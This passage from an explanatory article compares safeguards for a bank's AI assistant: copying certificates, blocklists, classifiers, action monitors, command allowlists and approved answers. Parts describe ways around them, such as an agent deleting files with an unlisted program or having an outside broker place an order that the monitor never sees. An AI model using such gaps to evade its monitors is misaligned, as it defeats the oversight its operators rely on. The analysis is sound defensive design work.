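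| Method | Total budget | Proved limit on the chance of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored Decoding, k = 0.5 | 100 nats | 63% |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 3 | 600 nats | none |
| Best of 64 drafts from the safe model | 4.16 nats | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |

The second row shows the setting that Vijayavallabh takes from the method's developers. Its budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 test passages, so the certificate covered none of them. The domain filter VALID has the same kind of threshold, since its bound is useful only for texts to which its guide assigns a low enough probability.

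Anchored Decoding still prevented copying at settings where its formal guarantee excludes nothing. Across nine pairs of models, copying began only when k reached roughly the safe model's average surprisal per token. For a 50-token passage, the guarantee stops excluding anything at a quarter of that value or less. A company that uses the method between these two values is relying on quite good experimental evidence rather than on the proof.

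In the third row, the program draws 64 complete answers from the safe model and sends the one that a scoring model prefers. A text of any length can be at most 64 times as likely as it is under the safe model. In the tests, this method copied none of 100 protected passages. But the answers can be no better than the safe model's best drafts, and the largest safe model to pass the checks had 7 billion parameters. On a server that runs only the safe model, the 64 drafts also took about 22 times as much computing as Anchored Decoding. Vijayavallabh concludes that no configuration in the study combined protection that outsiders can audit, competitive answers, a practical number of queries and an acceptable cost.

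MemFree did much better here than in the earlier comparison. It reduced the share of a passage's words that appeared in long near-copies from 42% to 2%, and it intervened on none of 850 ordinary prompts. This is probably because Vijayavallabh put the tested works on the list, whereas He and colleagues built the list from one passage that a program retrieved for each prompt. A blocklist works well when it includes the right book, but it does nothing for a book that nobody listed. A certificate has the advantage for new books, because a safe model that finished training before a book was written can't have memorized it, so the book needs no entry.

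When a list fails, a reader may recognize the passage, and the maintainer can add it the same day. There is no such warning if a safe model's training data contained the book without anyone noticing, so an auditor has to sample the model. If N samples contain no copy, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chance of a copy is below 3/N, or below 3n/N when the program picks the best of n drafts. For 64 drafts, showing that the chance is below 1% takes 19,200 samples, and the result covers only one work and one prompt.

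### Forbidden actions by an agent

The bank's second rule is that the assistant must not place an order before the customer has confirmed it. In 2000 Fred Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's actions, don't know what the program will do next and can only stop it. As *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) explains, such a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite action, and nothing that follows can undo it.

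"No order before a confirmation" is a safety property, but "every customer who orders eventually gets a receipt" is not, because the receipt could always still come, so the monitor never has a reason to stop the program. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions enforce more kinds of rule, according to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021). For example, the bank's monitor could send the receipt itself.

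Let Bad be the set of finite sequences of actions that break the rule, including every continuation of such a sequence. Amer and colleagues' second theorem is that an exact monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable. If Bad is undecidable, every monitor with no misses also prevents infinitely many permitted sequences. But when the rule names a set H of harmful actions, Bad is easy to decide, and a monitor that checks the next action and stops the program if that action is in H has no misses and no false alarms.

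This monitor can also handle the two-step program from the halting argument, which runs a program M and then orders 100 shares. The monitor lets M run. If the program then tries to place the order, the monitor stops it. If M never finishes, the program never tries to place the order.

This works only if someone has specified H and the monitor observes every action and can stop it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states more generally that a safeguard can suppress only events that its system controls and can judge only by what it observes. If the assistant emails an outside broker who then places the order, the bank's monitor observes only the email.

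#### Lists of commands

Many agents act by running commands on a computer. A blocklist of commands blocks exactly the commands on it, but developers usually want to prevent an effect, such as deleting files. If a developer blocks only the standard command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with another program or a script it writes.

An allowlist blocks any command that nobody foresaw, but it also interrupts work whenever a person has to approve a harmless one. Its entries need to have narrow effects, because a permitted program that can run any script lets nearly everything through.

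These lists become long. The test policy in *Tether* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions, has 24 rules, including seven that protect secrets, as well as many allowlists and exceptions for particular file paths. *Tether* describes writing such policies as tedious and error-prone, so it uses a proof to check the rules themselves. The developer describes a state that must never occur, such as a secret reaching an outside server, and a verifier tries either to prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to that state or to find one that does. For the test policy, the proof covers seven such requirements and action sequences of any finite length.

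A mistake in the list can then show up as a concrete sequence of actions before the agent runs, rather than through an incident. The proof still covers only the bad states that someone thought to describe. Such proofs are also unusual. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that the violation rates reported for existing guardrails on agents' tool calls are measured.

#### When every action is ordinary

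Suppose the assistant is allowed to read a customer's records, write a letter and send it. It does all three, and the letter recommends Halden Shipping. Each action is on the allowlist, but the harm is in the text, so the monitor has to check the letter before delivery, just as a filter does. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, no monitor is exact either.

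The bank could move the check to a later action. If the customer responds to the letter by ordering shares through the bank, the monitor can hold the order while the bank asks whether anyone advised her to buy. The monitor can't hold the order if she uses another broker.

### Open-ended advice

The bank could enforce the third rule, which bans recommending investments, with a phrase list, a classifier, a certificate or a fixed set of approved answers.

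The certificate is the least promising option. He and colleagues suggest that their method could enforce other policies if developers choose a safe model to suit each one. The bank would need a safe model trained on text without recommendations. Under the strict version of the bound, the assistant would then be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to recommend a share.

This works for a copied chapter because nobody writes the same chapter by accident. But a recommendation can be five words long, and any model that can discuss shares might write one. If the safe model does so once in 10,000 answers and k is 10, the bound is about 10%. Vijayavallabh had the same problem with trivia questions, where the answers were so short that even the 4.16-nat budget of the 64-draft method was too large to exclude anything for 35.4% of the questions. The bank would also have to remove every recommendation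 from the training data, and it would need a classifier to find them.

Some invented figures make the other three options easier to compare. Suppose customers ask 5,000 questions about investments a day, and without a filter the assistant would recommend something in 500 of its answers. The phrase list catches 60% of the recommendations and wrongly blocks 2% of the other answers. The classifier catches 95% and wrongly blocks 1%. The approved-answers option uses a second classifier to identify questions about investments. It misses 2% of them, which go to the unrestricted model, and the approved answers cover 80% of the rest.

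| Method | Recommendations sent per day | Customers left without an automatic answer, apart from correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 0 |
| Phrase list | 200 | 90 |
| Classifier | 25 | 45 |
| Approved answers | 10 | 980 |

The approved answers let through the fewest recommendations, all from the 100 questions that the second classifier missed. They also leave 980 customers a day for the staff, which is about 82 hours of work at five minutes each. A large bank might pay for that, but a small one would probably choose the classifier and accept 15 more recommendations.

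These figures are for ordinary customers. Someone who is trying to get a recommendation will succeed more often against all three methods. With approved answers, though, they can succeed only by disguising an investment question as something else, so the bank can concentrate its testing on disguised questions.

### Using the approaches together

| Approach | What it covers | What it assumes | Main cost | Who maintains it | How a failure shows |
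|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Listed strings, exactly | The list contains the right entries | Very little computing, some false alarms | An editor who adds and removes entries | Someone recognizes a forbidden text |
| Classifier | Most wordings of a rule | Live text resembles the test text | A second model, errors of both kinds | A team that retests it after each change | Only in a sample of passed answers |
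| Certificate against copying | Long texts and their near-copies | The safe model never learned the text | Weaker or slower answers | Whoever checks the safe model's training data | Rarely, unless someone samples the safe model |
| Monitor | Specified actions, exactly | It observes every action and can stop it | Interrupted tasks | Engineers, whenever the system gains a new tool | An unauthorized action in the records |
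| Approved answers | Every answer in the set | Staff have judged each one correctly | Unanswered questions | Staff who reread the set | A complaint about an approved answer |

The bank could combine these methods by using the monitor for orders, a MemFree list for the analysts' reports, approved answers for investment questions and a classifier for everything else the assistant writes. In the invented example, running the classifier on the 100 misdirected questions would reduce the ten recommendations a day to one every two days if the two classifiers' errors were independent. They probably aren't independent.

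Adding a filter can also change what a certificate guarantees. Suppose the bank puts a phrase list after a system with a proved bound. If the list replaces a blocked answer with a fixed refusal, no other text becomes more likely, so the bound still holds for everything except the refusal. If the system instead draws again until an answer passes, the answers that pass become more likely. When only one draft in ten passes, each of these answers can become up to ten times as likely, and the bound weakens by the same factor. A list that masks tokens during generation changes the probabilities at every step, so the bank would have to work out the bound again.

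If the bank switches to a new model, it has to run BEAVER again, because the results apply to one set of weights, and measure the classifier's error rates again on the new model's answers. The bounds from near access-freeness and VALID still hold for a new large model if the program that enforces them stays in place, but the bank has to recalculate them if it changes the safe model or the guide. The phrase list blocks the same strings as before, though the new model may phrase its recommendations differently. The monitor needs no change unless the new assistant can do something the old one couldn't.

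A new policy causes more problems for the proofs. If the bank starts requiring confirmation for sales as well as purchases, the old proof about the monitor is still correct, but it covers only purchases. The assistant can sell a customer's shares without asking her until someone rewrites the specification.
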